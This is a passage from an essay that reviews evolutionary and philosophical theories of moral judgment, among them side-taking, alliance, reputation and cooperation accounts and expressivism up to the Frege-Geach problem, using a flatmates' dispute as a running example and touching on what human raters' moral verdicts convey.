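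A better test would vary how much support people can expect for a claim while keeping the money constant. Kubinski (2016) did roughly this in *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness*, a master's thesis at Michigan State University. Players in two roles with opposing interests voted on how to divide a reward, and Kubinski varied the strength of the coalition that shared each player's interest. If people make whatever moral claims they can win support for, their claims should become more selfish as their coalition gets stronger. Kubinski found "qualified support" for this. Alliance theory, which holds that people fit their moral claims to their allies' interests, would predict much the same result.

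In all of these studies, the people making the judgments stood to gain or lose money. A typist who calls the proportional split fair has a stake in the answer, as Ben does when he argues that a last-minute shift excuses a broken promise. The studies don't test whether Anna and Ben's friends would settle on one rule.

### Onlookers with friends on one side

The eight-player game in *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment* makes people onlookers to other players' conflicts. Any two players could come into conflict over a resource, and whoever had more supporters won it. Each player ranked their loyalties to everyone else, and the software made them support whichever disputant they had ranked higher. Peter DeScioli and Erik Kimbrough also varied how much players knew about one another's loyalties, and more information led to more alliance-building.

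Players formed alliances quickly, which supports the theory's premise that loyalty is an easy way to choose sides. This doesn't show that moral rules can override loyalty, because players were ranking people and had no acts to condemn. If half of the disputes had involved, for example, a player who broke a promise, the experiment could have compared loyalty with moral rules.

Other economists have studied related games. *The back-scratching game* examines how two members of a group can keep choosing each other for a bonus even when others are more productive, which lowers the group's output. *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues* (2024) reports that groups tended to agree quickly on a first target to attack. This second result is a slight problem for side-taking theory, because if groups can unite against someone so easily, onlookers may not need moral judgment to coordinate. DeScioli and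 Kurzban can answer that groups need a method that doesn't keep picking the same victims, but the experiments would then have to show that moral judgment provides one.

Someone who follows a rule instead of siding with a friend risks the friendship. *Standing on principle*, published in July 2026, reports seven experiments in which people excused disloyalty when it rested on the disloyal person's own moral principle. Neither selfish nor altruistic motives excused it, so not every decent reason does.

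The researchers interpret this as support for side-taking theory, but their finding that other people's moral judgments don't excuse disloyalty could count against it. If moral judgment exists to align onlookers, "everyone agrees that you were wrong" might seem like an excellent excuse. One could reply that someone who follows the crowd may abandon Ben again next month however well he behaves, whereas someone who acts on a principle will support him whenever he keeps to it. But this reply relies on what the excuse reveals about a friend's character, which can explain the finding without any coordination among onlookers.

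In a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, Barakzai looked instead at how people react when their own friends take sides. She found that people accept a friend's disloyalty more readily after committing a moral transgression themselves. This makes the result more believable, although Barakzai's adviser, Alex Shaw, co-wrote *Equity or equality*.

Research by Weidman, Sowden, Berg and Kross suggests that people tend to put loyalty to a friend ahead of justice. *When Push Comes to Shove, Loyalty Trumps Justice*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, gives the example of a police officer asking whether you saw a friend steal a smartphone. People tend to protect the friend, though the researchers think that participants reasoned more objectively when they considered such situations in the third person. Side-taking theory can accommodate the loyalty, since a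 single police officer is not a crowd of onlookers who might split. That explanation needs evidence that people become less loyal when there is such a crowd.

### What does non-consequentialist judgment show?

A judgment is non-consequentialist if it depends on something besides the results of an act, such as whether the act was a killing or a lie. The most obvious objection to basing the theory on such judgments is that people also weigh results, often heavily. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, about four-fifths of participants in trolley studies approve of pulling the lever to divert the trolley, and about half approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, far more than in the figures DeScioli and Kurzban cite. The paper's own study found high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming community in Nicaragua.

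People's judgments also depend on how the question is worded. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes experiments led by Petko Kusev, in which participants were more willing to sacrifice one person when the question set out all the consequences of every option. Some apparent devotion to rules may therefore come from questions that leave out consequences.

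DeScioli accepts that people weigh outcomes, and calls them "hybrid Vulcan-Kantians", after the logical aliens of *Star Trek* and the philosopher Kant, who held that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. On this view, the side-taking theory has to explain only the Kantian part. DeScioli argues that this part is too large and too orderly to be a mistake, and cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned acts that they said did little or no harm. This is a good argument against the view that morality is only about welfare. But finding that people combine rules and outcomes gives the side-taking theory little support, because the theory allows any mixture of the two.

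The trolley figures create a more specific problem. A group of eight that matched them would split about six to two over pulling the lever and four to four, the most even split possible, over pushing the man off the footbridge. Yet the push is the case where DeScioli and Kurzban say moral judgment plays its distinctive role. Philosophers designed these dilemmas to be hard, and people surely agree far more about ordinary theft. Even so, in the footbridge case people judge an act apart from its results and still don't end up on the same side.

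There are also other explanations for why people reject the push.

- They may have learned a rule against killing. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found the same difference between cases in versions with little emotional force. Participants also distinguished between breaking a moral rule and doing something wrong all things considered.
- They may recoil from the act itself. Greene, in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, attributes the disapproval to the combination of using personal force and using someone's death as a means.
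- They may be judging, or displaying, character. The Cornell Daily Sun (2016) reports a study of over 2,400 people in which participants used others' answers to such dilemmas to decide how far to trust them with money. If refusing to kill makes someone seem a safer partner, people have a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with taking sides.

None of these strictly contradicts side-taking theory. Someone might learn a rule, feel revulsion at breaking it and trust others who feel the same, and all of this might have evolved because it helped onlookers coordinate. But these tendencies might equally have evolved for another reason, and people's answers to trolley problems would be the same either way.

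### How strong is the evidence?

The best-supported parts of the theory are the ones it shares with its rivals. Several independent teams have found that people judge acts partly by something other than their outcomes, and there is independent evidence that people favour principles that suit their interests. The contrast between onlookers and victims is more distinctive to this theory, but it comes from two small experiments by one team. The claim that a principle makes it easier to oppose a friend has moderate support, mostly from reactions to written stories. Games run by Handfield and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that omissions attract less blame because they leave little evidence.

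The central claim, that moral judgment evolved to put onlookers on the same side, rests mostly on plausibility. DeScioli or Kurzban co-authored nearly all the experiments designed around the theory. The results may still be right, but a team testing its own theory is less likely to look for conditions under which it fails. *The moral sword* (2025), a recent restatement of the theory, argues from evolutionary psychology, moral psychology and ordinary language. It also warns that moral condemnation can inflame hostilities between factions. That is expected when the factions don't share a rule, but it isn't much evidence of successful coordination.

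An experiment could test the central claim by having onlookers see a friend break an agreed rule, and varying how much they would lose by splitting into opposing sides and whether they all know that the others saw the offence. The theory predicts that more onlookers will turn against the friend when a split would do them more harm and the offence is public. People who value only the rule or only the friendship would have much less reason to respond to these changes. If neither change made a difference in a large study with real stakes, it would be hard to argue that moral judgment serves to get people onto the same side.

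## Do judgments follow allies, reputation or cooperation instead?

People might condemn Ben to help Anna because she is their friend, to show that they keep their own promises, or to protect an arrangement that benefits everyone who shares a flat. Each of these reasons is the basis of a rival to the account that moral judgment serves to get onlookers onto one side. The accounts overlap, and one verdict could serve several purposes, but they differ on what would make a verdict change.

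### Moral claims as a way to recruit allies

Tooby and Cosmides, in *Groups in Mind*, argue that humans evolved a psychology for managing coalitions through a long history of war and group rivalry. Three people can usually beat two, so anyone who can recruit supporters has an advantage, and moral claims are one way to recruit them. If the group adopts a rule that suits one member, other people will enforce it for her. Like DeScioli, Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect people to fight over the rules. Tolerance of infidelity, for example, favours attractive men at the expense of unattractive husbands.

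Tooby and Cosmides use what they call the ladder effect to explain why moral claims aren't openly selfish. If Anna says "Ben hurt me", she will win over only her personal allies. To recruit people who barely know her, she has to turn the complaint into something useful to them, such as "flatmates must give notice when their plans change". As the audience grows, people move from saying "I support Anna" to stating a rule about what anyone in a given situation must do. Favouritism also becomes harder to defend, because it benefits a smaller share of the group and annoys a larger one. Tooby and Cosmides expect large groups to endorse impartiality in public, even if people secretly don't practise it.

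So this account and side-taking theory predict similar verdicts when a big enough crowd is watching. They differ more in small groups, where Anna's friends need a general rule less.

Alliance theorists can also explain why onlookers get involved, which side-taking theorists mostly assume they will. They compare an onlooker to a banker, whose best customer is someone with a temporary problem who needs a loan now and is likely to repay it later. A person who has just been wronged is often in that position, so a little support from an onlooker can help them a lot and may be returned.

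On this view, people should care about harm, because harm creates the need. This could explain why people judge a lie less harshly when it benefits someone other than the liar, although a defender of side-taking theory could reply that the shared rule has an exception for kind lies. The banker comparison also suggests that people might judge acts impartially and still play favorites when they take sides, because an onlooker needs an accurate idea of how much trouble Ben is in before deciding whether he is worth defending. If so, the same rater could give different answers to "How wrong was Ben?" and "Whose side are you on?"

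### Do principles come from alliances?

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) apply alliance theory to politics. They argue that people's political beliefs derive from alliances, which vary between countries and periods, and not, as is widely thought, from abstract values such as equality or respect for authority. People tend to ally with those who resemble them, are useful to them, or share their friends and enemies. They then defend their allies by excusing their wrongs, exaggerating their grievances and blaming their failures on circumstances. Because different allies need different defences, people end up with principles that often contradict one another.

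The blog Exploring the Problem Space quotes an example in which an insurance policy charged higher premiums in a high-risk neighbourhood. Participants' opposition to the unequal prices depended strongly on who lived there. Pinsof and colleagues reason that people who valued equality for its own sake would have objected whoever lived there. But participants might have applied a different principle, that unequal prices are worse when they fall on people who already face discrimination, which would produce the same answers. To distinguish this principle from support for allies, a study would need groups that are equally disadvantaged but differ in whose allies they are.

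It is also hard to tell whether an alliance or a shared value came first. Brandt and Cassario, in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, place the theory in a long tradition of research on how attitudes to groups organise political beliefs. As their title suggests, shared alliances can be difficult to separate from conflicts between worldviews. Someone might defend environmentalists because they are allies, or might count them as allies because both care about forests, in which case the value explains the alliance.

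*The Dangers of Alliances Caused the Evolution of Moral Principles* (2023), DeScioli's reply to Pinsof and colleagues, argues that impartial rules evolved as a solution to the arms race of alliances. Evidence of partisan judgment therefore doesn't refute side-taking theory, but it does limit how much of everyday judgment the theory can explain. If most people mostly argue for their allies, impartial rules do little to coordinate them.

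### Punishing outsiders and avoiding them

Experiments on punishment give a cleaner test than political opinions, because researchers can keep the act fixed and change only the actor's group. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, by Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, reports two such studies with American online workers. In each round, a "Decider" chose between two gambles for splitting a dollar with the participant. The selfish option had a two-thirds chance of giving the Decider the whole dollar and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair option reversed those odds. This design separates what the Decider intended from what happened, since a fair choice could still leave the participant with nothing.

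Some participants could then change the Decider's pay, at no cost to themselves. Others could keep the Decider for another round or switch to a new one. In the first study, which had 659 participants after exclusions, a word search placed people on "Team Cat" or "Team Owl". Participants who could change pay took an average of about 3 cents from Deciders on the other team and 1 cent from those on their own. Participants who could switch partners were equally willing to keep Deciders from either team.

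The second study had 600 participants and used their positions on abortion as the groups.

| Response to the Decider | Same position | No position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 30 cents | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| Switched to a new partner | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Disagreeing with the Decider about abortion raised the rate of punishment by 13 percentage points. A selfish choice by the Decider raised it by about 12, so politics affected punishment roughly as much as the Decider's intentions did. The selfish choice changed the rate of switching partners by about 41 points, while political disagreement changed it by 3, which was not statistically significant.

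Loustau and colleagues suggest that punishment is often a collective act that marks a group's boundaries, whereas people choose partners for their own benefit. A simpler explanation may be that participants couldn't use rejection to avoid the other group, because each rejected partner was replaced by someone from the same group. Punishment was also free, and participants might show less bias if they had to pay to punish.

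The people punishing had lost money themselves, so these results don't directly show how onlookers behave. Loustau and colleagues report that earlier research on onlookers is mixed. Onlookers often punish outsiders more harshly, but in some experiments they punish members of their own group more, for instance when guilt is nearly certain. Harsher punishment of outsiders fits alliance theory. Harsher punishment of group members is harder to explain this way, unless groups also discipline members who are a burden as allies. If onlookers were applying a shared rule, we would expect them to punish both equally, which they did in neither case.

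Saying that Ben was in the wrong is closer to punishing him than to deciding whether to live with him, so a rater's verdict is more likely to show group bias than a choice of partner is. Whether it does depends on whether the rater knows which group Ben belongs to and cares about it.

### Judging to look good

Condemning someone can also benefit the condemner. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this with a two-stage game in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). First, a participant could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money with someone else. Then another player decided how much money to entrust to the participant. Players entrusted more to participants who had punished, and those participants did return more. When participants could also help the victim, which is better evidence of generosity, they punished less, and punishing improved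 their reputations less.

That last result is the most informative. If people punished only to deter selfishness or to show which side they were on, it is less clear why they would punish less when they had another way to look generous. However, selfless concern for the victim could explain some of the drop, since helping repairs the harm directly.

If punishment advertises the punisher, people should punish more when someone can see them. In *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007), participants could pay to punish a player who had betrayed another player's trust. They spent more when someone else would learn of their decision, even if that was only the experimenter. Side-taking theory, which Kurzban and DeScioli developed, can also explain this result because it relies on public signals. The result is stronger evidence against the view that verdicts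 simply reflect private values, since punishment for the same offence varied with who would know about it.

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied how far people will go to appear fair while serving themselves. *In a Very Different Voice* (1997) reports an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked participants to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win prizes and the other was dull. The researchers suggested flipping a coin and left participants alone to decide. Ten of the 20 flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task, far more than chance would predict. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues placed a mirror in front of some participants, and half of those who then flipped the coin gave themselves the better task.

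The samples were small, but the mirror result suggests that people also care about looking fair to themselves. Tooby and Cosmides would expect the hypocrisy because, in their account, each person benefits when everyone else follows a rule. People should therefore support the rule in public and make exceptions for themselves in private. Batson's participants knew which procedure was fair and would probably have sincerely endorsed it, but their endorsement would have been a poor guide to what they did when fairness went against their own interests.

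On social media, approval from others can teach people to express more moral outrage. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. Events that made outrage both more common and more popular could explain some of this pattern, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they controlled the rewards. Participants learned to favour outraged posts when those posts earned more approval. This process resembles preference training on a small scale, with likes in place of a reward model.

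The reputation account doesn't explain why people think breaking a promise is wrong. Condemning Ben makes a person look trustworthy only if the audience already disapproves of broken promises. The account therefore needs another theory to explain where the rules come from, and is better at explaining how loudly people condemn an act than which acts they condemn.

### Does reputation matter to an anonymous rater?

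Contractors who compare a model's answers in private have little reputation to gain. If people stopped caring about their reputation when nobody was watching, these private ratings would be largely free of that concern, even if it shaped judgments on social media.

Raters are sometimes more closely observed than this suggests. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole use pseudonyms, but other users vote their comments up or down. Contractors work for a company that can check their answers, so their position is similar to that of the participants whose only audience was the experimenter. But a contractor's best way to impress the company may be to follow its instructions and agree with other raters. This could make verdicts more conventional without increasing the outrage they express.

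Reputation might also affect people when they have no audience. In *Signaling when no one is watching* (2020), Jillian Jordan and David Rand propose that people use the rule of thumb that someone is usually watching, which is often true in daily life, and carry it over to situations where no one is. They tested the idea on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, including rating data for AI developers. Participants responded anonymously to someone who had behaved selfishly. Some could also share money themselves, which would have been a better way to show they were trustworthy.

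Participants reported more outrage and paid more to punish when they had no opportunity to share. The outrage experiments had 8,440 participants in total, and the anonymous punishment experiments had 6,076. In the punishment experiments, the opportunity to share made more difference to people who tended to rely on intuition than to those who thought things through, as one would expect if the effect came from a rule of thumb.

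The difference may also have arisen because people who declined to share felt hypocritical about condemning someone else's selfishness, or more sympathetic towards it. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that these reasons don't fully explain the results. Samples this large can also detect effects too small to matter in practice. But the participants were the same kind of people as many raters and worked in much the same conditions, so anonymity alone doesn't guarantee that a verdict is unaffected by concern for reputation.

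The experiments measured how strongly people condemned a selfish act. They don't show that concern for reputation leads anonymous people to blame a different person. In the flatmates' case, concern for reputation might make a rater prefer a stern answer about Ben to a gentle one without changing the rater's view that Ben was at fault.

### Morality as a set of solutions to cooperation

The cooperation account comes closest to what developers assume about moral feedback. If moral rules exist because they help people cooperate, moral judgments should carry information about what makes people better off together.

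*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) starts from situations in which everyone can gain. Suppose two people want the same piece of land. A rule that whoever had it first keeps it spares them a fight that would hurt both. Respect for property is therefore a form of cooperation, even though only one of them gets the land. Curry and colleagues identify six other forms: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors and dividing disputed resources. Their theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven morally good.

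They tested this in an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies. Of 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and related topics, 761 contained a moral evaluation of at least one of the seven behaviours, giving 962 evaluations. All but one were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs showed the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

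A score of 961 out of 962 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Coders were told to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made negative results unlikely. Two of the three coders helped write the study, and the coders often disagreed at first about whether a paragraph qualified, though never about whether an evaluation was positive or negative. Coverage also varied, from 54 societies for respect for property to only nine for dividing disputed resources, partly because the coders excluded general praise of sharing. The survey is good evidence that these forms of cooperation are widely admired, but it doesn't show how much people admire them or which they put first when two conflict.

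Curry and colleagues counted siding with one's family in a dispute and siding with one's group as cooperative behaviours. If many societies consider such loyalty a moral duty, then a friend of Anna's who backs her whatever she did may be following morality rather than betraying it. This fits poorly with side-taking theory, in which moral judgment is an alternative to loyalty. Curry and colleagues also found nine passages in which duties to family and group conflicted, and had the impression that societies ranked the two differently.

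In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber argue that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose Anna and Ben save £300 a month by sharing a flat, and Ben arranges the bills so that he gets £200 of the saving and Anna gets £100. Anna could get £150 with a flatmate who splits the saving evenly, so she loses £50 a month by staying. If such flatmates are easy to find, she will leave, and Ben will lose his £200. Over many generations, losses like these could favour people who really care about dividing gains in a way that both partners can accept.

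The argument works less well when one partner can't leave. If Anna has no other partner to turn to, Ben can keep his £200, and the theory has to explain why onlookers would still call that unfair. Baumard and colleagues can answer that a sense of fairness evolved where people usually had alternatives, and now operates even where they don't.

### Rules that seem to help nobody

Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban object, in a comment published with Curry and colleagues' survey, that many moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation or even prevent it. They argue that India's prohibition on killing cows has led to overgrazing and hunger, and that bans on selling kidneys stop exchanges that would benefit both buyer and seller. They also note that participants in the experiment on killing one brother to save five judged this as impermissible as killing one stranger to save five, although they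 were more willing to kill the brother. This difference between what people would do for relatives and what they think morally acceptable is difficult to explain if moral judgment evolved to help relatives.

Curry and colleagues reply that cooperative strategies are simple rules, so they will sometimes misfire, especially in new situations such as organ transplants. They add that people will favour whichever cooperative solution benefits them most, and that people may regard the cows as family, as a symbol of their group, as deserving gratitude, or as a sign of wealth. Any of these explanations might be right, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can choose among four of them after the fact. In another comment on the survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would falsify the theory, and points out that people moralise many things besides cooperation, including sex and the treatment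 of the dead.

Rules about purity are the hardest cases, because they often condemn private pleasures that harm nobody. Baumard and Léo Fitouchi trace these rules to beliefs about self-control. People who think that heavy drinking or casual sex weakens self-control may expect those who indulge to become unreliable partners. In *The puritanical moral contract*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023) defend this explanation against critics who questioned, among other things, the role of such beliefs and the link between morality and cooperation. The explanation can be tested, because it implies that people who don't believe a pleasure weakens self-control should condemn it less. It also weakens the connection between verdicts and welfare, because the belief can be false, and a verdict might then track what people think supports cooperation rather than what does.

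A mathematical model supports part of both positions. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025) study pairs of players who each choose between two actions. Players choose as if a moral payoff were added to their material payoff, but evolutionary success depends only on the material payoff. For example, someone who could gain 3 by cheating and 2 by cooperating will cooperate if cheating carries a moral penalty of 2. A moral principle is stable if, when a few people adopt a different one, those who still hold it do at least as well materially, on average, as those who switched.

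Avataneo and colleagues modelled five principles: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All five can be stable, and every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different moralities can coexist. But some stable principles leave the players no better off than if they had pursued only their material interests. When the moral payoff is so large that material payoffs no longer affect decisions, as with a taboo that people keep even while starving, it never makes the players better off as a group.

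The model shows that a useless rule can survive without helping onlookers take sides, which weakens the argument that harmful rules are evidence for side-taking theory. It also shows that a rule's survival doesn't prove that it benefits anyone, so there is less reason to treat moral verdicts as information about welfare. The model covers only two-person games, mostly between players who can see each other's principles, so it provides little evidence about disputes with an audience.

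### What would make a verdict change?

All four accounts can explain why most people blame Ben. An identity swap can distinguish between some of them. It keeps the act fixed and changes only who did it, who suffered it or who is asking. Changing the audience or the benefits at stake can also distinguish between some of the accounts.

| Account | Act | Actor's group | Audience | Joint benefit | Effect of an identity swap |
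|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-taking | Strong effect, through a shared rule | Little effect where people share a rule | Strong effect: verdicts matter when others know of the offence | No direct effect | Little or none |
| Alliance | Supplies arguments for or against | Strong effect if the rater has allies or rivals involved | More partial among allies, more general before strangers | Allies' benefit counts most | Verdict shifts towards whoever is now the ally |
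| Reputation | Matters if the audience cares about it | Depends on the audience's loyalties | Strong effect, some of which may persist in private | Matters if concern for it looks good | None before an impartial audience, a shift before a partisan one |
| Cooperation | Strong effect if it helps or harms cooperation | Matters where people owe special duties to family or group | Little direct effect | Strong effect, or at least believed benefit | None between strangers, a change if the relationship changes |

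If raters don't know Anna or Ben, swapping the names should not change their judgments under any of these accounts. A rater who is indifferent to both flatmates has no ally to protect, so a consistent answer would not count against alliance theory. The swap is informative when the rater has a reason to favour one of them, for example if the story reveals that Ben supports the rater's political party.

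Identity swaps are less useful for separating side-taking from cooperation, since both accounts predict that strangers will be treated equally. Changing the consequences would help more. Suppose the plumber had cancelled on Thursday night, so Anna lost nothing by Ben's absence, but Ben didn't know this when he left for work. He still broke the same promise. Side-taking theory predicts nearly the same verdict if the shared rule concerns promises. A cooperation account predicts a milder verdict if people judge the actual loss, but the same verdict if they judge whether Ben is a reliable flatmate.

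## What does a moral judgment convey if it expresses an attitude?

A theory of why people condemn Ben doesn't settle what they mean when they call him wrong. Expressivists think such a judgment mainly expresses an attitude or a plan, while cognitivists think it states a belief, which may be true or false. Philosophers often separate beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", a distinction that Brokensha (2019), in *Beliefs, Desires, & Hybrids*, traces to Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should drop the belief on finding none, but someone who wants milk there can keep the desire and go shopping. Expressivists think moral judgments are more like desires in this respect.

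### Exclamations, influence and commands

Ayer gave an early and blunt version of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing beyond "You stole that money". "Wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval without reporting it, much like a tone of horror or a row of exclamation marks. Similarly, a bored person can show boredom by tone of voice or say "I am bored", but only the statement could be false.

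People who disagree about Ben therefore don't contradict each other. If one stranger blames Ben and another blames Anna, each is expressing a feeling, and Ayer sees no sense in asking which of them is right. He thinks that apparent disputes about value are really disputes about facts, such as a person's motive or the effects of an act, and that people who agree on all the facts and still differ have no arguments left. The flatmates' case casts some doubt on the claim that such disputes are really about facts. All 100 strangers read the same story, and although some may have filled in the gaps differently, that seems unlikely to explain every disagreement among them.

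Stevenson's account in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) allows for real disagreement. Suppose one person wants to go to the cinema and another wants to go to a concert. They may agree on every fact about the evening and still disagree, because they want different things and neither is content to leave the other's wish unchanged. Stevenson calls this "disagreement in interest" and thinks moral disputes have the same form.

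On this view, moral words mostly serve to influence people. A person who tells a thief that stealing is wrong is trying to get him to disapprove of it too. If the thief accepted that everyone disapproves but still felt no disapproval himself, the speaker would feel that the argument had failed. Stevenson roughly translates "This is good" as "I do like this; do so as well". The translation is only rough because nobody can like something on command, so moral words have to work by suggestion.

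Stevenson also rejects the idea that "good" means "approved by most people", because a vote could then prove a moral claim. Someone can know that 58 of 100 strangers blame Ben and still sensibly ask whether Ben was wrong. A tally of votes on Reddit therefore describes the commenters' attitudes, but each commenter was expressing an attitude and inviting readers to share it.

Such invitations can spread an attitude through a community, as each listener who comes to approve of something calls it good to someone else, until most people hold similar attitudes. This helps explain how a group comes to share a rule, which DeScioli and Kurzban leave largely open. But the same process could produce two hostile camps if people mostly listen to their friends. Stevenson accepts that no amount of evidence will settle some disagreements, such as one between a poor man and a rich man about unemployment relief.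 One of them might still win the other over by describing hardship movingly, which Stevenson regards as persuasion rather than proof.

According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) defended rational argument against the "propaganda" that Hare thought Stevenson was encouraging. Hare treated moral judgments as prescriptions, which resemble commands but apply to everyone in a relevantly similar position. Unlike the command "Stay in on Friday", telling Ben "You ought to have stayed in" commits the speaker to the same verdict on Anna if she breaks a similar promise.

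Hare also pointed out that commands have a logic. From "Take all the boxes to the station" and "This is one of the boxes", it follows that one should take this box to the station. If Hare is right, a rater who blames Ben but excuses Anna for the same act is being inconsistent, whatever the rater feels about either of them. An identity swap would expose the inconsistency. Hare's claim is about what moral words commit people to, and people may often fail to honour that commitment.

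### Gibbard's argument from coordination

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) presents the version of expressivism closest to side-taking theory. Gibbard later recalled, in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), that the book described the state of mind behind a normative claim as "accepting a system of norms". Pérez Carballo and Santorio, in *Communication for Expressivists* (2016), explain this as the attitude that determines what a person regards as required, permitted or forbidden, and add that Gibbard expects this attitude to play a central role in an evolutionary explanation of how people coordinate.

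In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) presents the argument as speculation. His example is a quarrel over a piece of cake, which here takes place between the flatmates.

1. Feelings lead to actions. Resentment, for instance, inclines people to punish. Because actions affect how many descendants a person leaves, natural selection shapes the emotions that prompt them.
2. Ben takes a piece of cake that Anna had hoped to eat, and Anna feels a flash of resentment.
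3. Anna can reason about the feeling in words. She may conclude that Ben had as much right to the cake as she did, and her resentment may fade. If she complains instead, the others may set her straight.
4. If her feelings never respond to reasoning or correction, she will keep acting on grievances that nobody else accepts, which may leave her with fewer descendants. Selection therefore favours people who can govern their emotions through norms that they can put into words and discuss.
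5. Moral judgments are one use of this ability. To judge an act wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants resentment from other people and guilt from the person who did it.

Gibbard compares such judgments to plans. Anna can't choose to stop resenting Ben, but judging that resentment is unwarranted works somewhat like a plan not to resent him. Gibbard also separates verdict from feeling more clearly than Ayer does. Anna might stay angry about the cake for a week while sincerely judging that Ben did nothing wrong.

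The norms coordinate feelings, which is easiest to see when the two flatmates are alone. If Anna resents the missed plumber and Ben feels guilty, he will probably apologise and they can move on. If she doesn't resent it and he doesn't feel guilty, they have nothing to settle. They are in conflict if Anna feels wronged and Ben feels entitled to his shift. This is a coordination game in which the players' feelings have to match, and a shared norm about promises helps them do so. *On the Importance of Conversation* (Morris, 2010) quotes Gibbard's claim that people work out "how to live" by talking, which on this account includes working out what to resent.

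According to side-taking theory, two people have little use for moral judgment when there are no onlookers to win over, but in Gibbard's account they have a use for it even then. The accounts agree on the third step, where the rest of the group corrects Anna. They differ again over which norms are adequate. A norm that only produced matching feelings could be as arbitrary as a rule that only got onlookers to take the same side, but people who discuss how to live will also argue about whether a norm is worth having.

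The fourth step is the weakest. Anna would avoid the same harms if she kept her resentment but hid it, or if she deferred to whoever was most powerful. Selection against open quarrels doesn't by itself favour people who sincerely accept the group's norms. Gibbard can reply that sincere people are more convincing and put less effort into pretending, but that is a further claim about evolution that needs its own evidence.

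### Is coordination enough?

Pérez Carballo and Santorio argue that people who discuss right and wrong want more than coordination. People could coordinate by flipping a coin, but they don't settle moral disagreements that way. They conclude that speakers must assume there is one standard on which everyone's attitudes ought to converge.

The argument also raises a difficulty for side-taking theory, because the eight mutual friends could flip a coin in every dispute. All eight would then back the same flatmate, and neither flatmate would always win. DeScioli and Kurzban could reply that good behavior would not protect anyone from losing a coin flip, and that Anna's friends and Ben's would first have to agree to use a coin. Onlookers can also use moral judgment to coordinate unconsciously while believing that they are after the truth. Speakers' assumptions in a conversation are therefore weak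 evidence about why moral judgment evolved.

The reverse inference, from a coordinating function to expressivism, is no safer. In *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, Suikkanen (2023) describes hunters who must find animals, chase them and release traps. Everyone would prefer to release the traps, so the hunters need to agree on who ought to do what and then feel motivated to do it. Expressivists can easily explain the motivation because they think the judgment is itself something like a desire or plan. But a belief that reliably produced the motivation would serve the hunters just as well, and Suikkanen says the evolutionary considerations are neutral between expressivism and cognitivism.

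Neil Sinclair (2012) argues in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements* that the function of moral judgments gives them both descriptive and directive content, which directly supports neither expressivism nor the view that they are beliefs. Sinclair's later book, *Practical expressivism*, treats morality as a device for coordinating on mutually beneficial patterns of behaviour, and holds that moral judgments express practical states such as preferences and plans. This account makes expressivism more attractive because it explains why people would make moral judgments even if there were no moral facts to discover, but it doesn't rule out that the judgments are beliefs.

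### The Frege-Geach problem

The main objection to expressivism concerns ordinary reasoning. Peter Geach developed it in the 1960s from a point made by the logician Gottlob Frege, that a sentence can occur inside a longer one without anyone asserting it. Consider this inference:

- Lying is wrong.
- If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
- Therefore, getting your brother to lie is wrong.

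The inference is plainly valid. On Ayer's view, someone who says "Lying is wrong" is expressing disapproval of lying. But someone who doesn't disapprove of lying can still accept that if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong too. So on this view, the words "lying is wrong" seem to express disapproval when they stand alone and something else after "if". An argument isn't valid if its key phrase changes meaning partway through, as in "Ben went to the bank, banks have water beside them, so Ben went somewhere with water".

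Gibbard describes the content of a moral claim by the norms it does not rule out, as Pérez Carballo and Santorio explain. A complete system of norms classifies every possible act as forbidden, required, or permitted but not required. For the two acts in the example, we only need to know which of them the norms forbid.

| What the norms do | Fits "Lying is wrong" | Fits the conditional |
|---|---|---|
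| Forbid lying and getting your brother to lie | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid lying, allow getting your brother to lie | Yes | No |
| Allow lying, forbid getting your brother to lie | No | Yes |
| Allow both | No | Yes |

Only the norms in the top row fit both premises, and they forbid getting your brother to lie. So anyone who accepts the premises has ruled out every system of norms that doesn't fit the conclusion. "Lying is wrong" contributes the same thing to every sentence it appears in, because it always picks out the same set of norms.

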